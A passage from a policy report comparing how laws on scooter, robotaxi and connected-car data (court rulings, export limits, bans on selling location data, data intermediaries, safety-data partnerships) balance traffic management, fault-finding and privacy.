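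Riders had good reason to worry. Someone who saw a neighbour unlock a scooter at 8:02 could look up the matching trip record and see where the trip ended. That record could also reveal a visit to a clinic or a political meeting, and police might later ask the city for it.

Justin Sanchez, who used scooters in Los Angeles, sued the city in 2020, arguing that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that he had the right to sue but rejected his claim.

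The court relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Sanchez knew that the scooter company tracked its scooters, and he chose to rent one. The court therefore found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, so collecting it was not a search.

Sanchez had cited *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records. The Ninth Circuit saw two main differences. People take phones almost everywhere and find them hard to live without, which is not true of scooters, and the scooter data covered separate trips by many riders rather than one person's movements. The court also rejected Sanchez's claim under a California privacy law because that law did not let him bring this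 kind of lawsuit.

The reasoning is plausible for someone who occasionally rents a scooter, but weaker for someone who takes a robotaxi every day. Ströbl and Kapp's attack showed that a person's trips may still be linked to each other after the name is removed. The reasoning is weaker still for a privately owned car that reports its position all the time, which is much more like a phone. The court decided only what the Constitution allows, so a state or city can still set stricter limits.

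A city can achieve most of its aims with much less data:

| What the city wants to know | Data that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Whether a company has too many vehicles | A daily count |
| Whether it serves poorer districts | Monthly pick-ups in each district |
| How far its vehicles drive empty | Total distance with and without passengers |
| Where to build a pick-up area | Pick-ups by block and hour, without very small counts |
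| Which vehicle blocked a bus lane | One vehicle's position for a few minutes |

Inspectors can check a company's totals without collecting records of every trip. This addresses the city's best objection, that a company could falsify those totals. The inspectors could note 60 random vehicles on the street and later ask the company to prove that it counted each one. If the company had left out 5% of its vehicles, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

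### State and city rules for robotaxis

American cities usually have less power over robotaxis than over scooters, because states issue the robotaxi permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether autonomous vehicles may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Companies that carry passengers must regularly report their trips to the commission, including the areas where they pick people up and drop them off.

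Reporting a trip's start and end areas is safer than reporting addresses, but it does not make every trip anonymous, because only a few people may share the same combination of home and work areas. Including the exact time of each trip could make people even easier to identify. The commission could publish monthly trip totals for each pair of areas and leave out pairs with very few trips.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 improves traffic management without giving cities trip data. Emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. The officials don't need to know who is in each car or where it was going.

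Texas bars its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles. Under a 2025 state law, companies need state authorisation to run commercial vehicles without a driver, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The ban on city regulation spares companies from different data demands in every city, and prevents cities from building their own archives of passengers' trips. But it also prevents Austin from requiring data on how much robotaxis drive without passengers, even if they are making its traffic worse.

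### Limits on sending data abroad

China restricts the export of vehicle data mainly for national security. Under rules in force since October 2021, companies must store "important data" in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. This category includes data on traffic around military sites, some data on traffic volumes, video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people.

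The same rules encourage companies to process data inside the car, collect nothing by default and make data no more precise than a function needs. If a company cannot get consent from people its cameras film, it must anonymise the video before sending it outside the car, for example by blurring faces. On paper, this requirement protects bystanders more specifically than the European board's guidelines do.

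China's rules on vehicle data do much less to protect people from the Chinese government. Electric cars in China must send live data, including their location, to state-linked monitoring platforms. Storing data in the country keeps it from foreign governments but makes it easier for Chinese authorities to obtain.

Limits on exporting vehicle data usually have little effect on traffic control, since traffic signals in Shanghai can operate without a server in Germany. But the limits can make it harder to find out who was at fault in a crash. If a German carmaker's engineers need the original video to test their software, they may have to work in China or wait for approval.

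A US Commerce Department rule that took effect in March 2025 bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian communication or automated driving software, beginning with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware begins with model year 2030. The department was worried that a foreign government could collect data from the cars or control them remotely.

This rule does not stop an American carmaker from selling its customers' locations to an American data broker. A separate Justice Department rule restricts the sale of sensitive data in bulk, including precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices, to China, Russia and four other countries. Both rules give almost no protection to a driver who fears that an insurer or a former partner will get this data.

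### Limits on selling data

State law mostly governs sales of vehicle data within the United States. In California, people can tell a company to stop selling their personal information and to limit its use of their precise location. These rights work only if people know about the sale and can easily object. In March 2025, the state's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because the company demanded too much information from people who wanted to opt out.

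Maryland and Oregon go further and ban the sale of precise location data even if the person agrees. Both states define precise location as accurate to within 1,750 feet (533 metres). These bans prevent the kind of confusing enrolment that the Federal Trade Commission alleged against General Motors, because a company cannot rely on consent that people gave without understanding it.

A ban on sales could also affect traffic engineers. "Sale" generally includes an exchange for money or anything else of value, so a carmaker that charged a city's contractor for vehicle trajectories might break the law. Blurring the positions enough to avoid the ban would make them useless for timing traffic signals.

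The laws exempt data that nobody can reasonably link to a person or device. Total delays at a busy junction should qualify. Detailed trajectories like those from Pontiac are much less certain to qualify, because someone might identify a driver from a trip's start and end points. The bans therefore give carmakers a good reason to calculate the results themselves and sell only totals.

Congress has not passed a general privacy law, partly because its members disagree about whether it should override stricter state laws. The REPAIR Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require manufacturers to give vehicle owners and the repair shops they choose access to the data needed for repairs. It resembles part of the EU's Data Act but would do little to limit sales of location data. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

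### Neutral servers and data intermediaries

If companies don't trust each other, an independent organisation can hold or exchange their data. In a neutral server arrangement, a carmaker supplies data to an outside firm, which passes it to garages, insurers or cities. A garage can then serve its customers without revealing their identities to the carmaker, which may be a competitor.

Germany's car industry association, VDA (2025), promotes ADAXO, its own system for sharing vehicle data, as a way to meet the Data Act's requirements. Such a system can save companies from negotiating separately with every manufacturer, but carmakers still have a lot of control if they design it and decide which data it includes.

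EU law requires data intermediaries to register and forbids them to use the data for their own purposes. According to WiredGov, the Digital Omnibus would end compulsory registration to make it easier for new companies to enter the market. This may help small companies, but would also make it harder for drivers to check who has their data.

Companies that broker vehicle data have had trouble making money. Wejo, a British company that sold data from connected cars and had General Motors as an investor, collapsed in 2023. Its Israeli competitor Otonomo merged with a roadside assistance company the same year. These cases suggest that a city should not rely on one commercial supplier for its traffic data. They also raise the privacy question of who could acquire a failing company's database, which may be one of its most valuable assets.

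A neutral server mainly protects companies from each other. If it combines trips from several carmakers, drivers may be more exposed than before, because one data theft could reveal all those trips. An intermediary avoids most of this risk if it receives only totals or encrypted data it cannot read.

### Partnerships that pool safety data

Partnerships with a narrow purpose have produced better evidence of success. In the US, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety includes NHTSA and several carmakers. The carmakers tell MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which safety features each vehicle has. MITRE matches this information to police crash reports and gives the members combined results, so no company sees another's data.

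The partnership's 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles. It found that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes into the car ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. One manufacturer, with fewer crashes to study, would have had more trouble measuring such a small improvement. Random variation alone is typically about 10% with 100 relevant crashes, but only about 3% with 1,000.

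The researchers needed to know which vehicles crashed and what equipment they had, but not where those vehicles went on other days. An injured person can use the results to help argue that a safer design was feasible, but not to show who had the green light in a particular collision.

In Europe, carmakers including BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo share warnings with road authorities and navigation companies through a partnership called Data for Road Safety. If a car detects a slippery road, its manufacturer can report the danger and its location so that other members can warn drivers. Members agree to use the data only for road safety. The partnership provides some of the data missing from the national access points, but manufacturers can choose not to join.

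Both partnerships depend on trust, and companies may leave if regulators use their data to punish them. A partnership therefore cannot replace compulsory crash reports. It works better for questions that all members want answered, such as whether a safety feature works or where a road is icy.

### Comparison of the rules

| Rule | Traffic flow | Finding fault | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and purpose limitation | Can support fixed signal plans; probably too few cars for real-time control | Works poorly if the person at fault can refuse; needs exceptions for crashes | Strong on paper; weak for passengers, bystanders and broadcasts |
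| User's right to pass data on | Useful for fleets; few individuals will bother | Gives owners video and speed, but not what the software recognised | Good if users choose carefully; other drivers may lose out |
| Public body's right to demand data in an emergency | Helps in floods and similar events; little use for daily traffic | Almost none | Good if the law defines emergencies narrowly |
| National access points | Good for warnings and route advice; may miss carmakers' data | Little, apart from showing road conditions | Good, because users need no individual trips |
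| City demands for every trip | Detailed data for planning and enforcement | May show where a fleet vehicle was, but not exactly how it moved | Poor; totals and spot checks would meet most needs |
| Export limits | Little direct effect | Can delay analysis by engineers abroad | Protects against some foreign access, but not domestic misuse |
| Bans on selling precise locations | May block sales of trajectories, but generally allow totals | Little effect on evidence that a court orders | Strong against data brokers; does not stop the original collection |
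| Neutral servers and intermediaries | Can combine several carmakers' data; commercial suppliers may fail | Could preserve an independent copy if designed to do so | Depends on whether they hold trips or only totals |
| Pooled safety-data partnerships | Useful for warnings about dangerous roads | Can support claims about a design, but not settle one collision | Good if members share only what each safety question needs |
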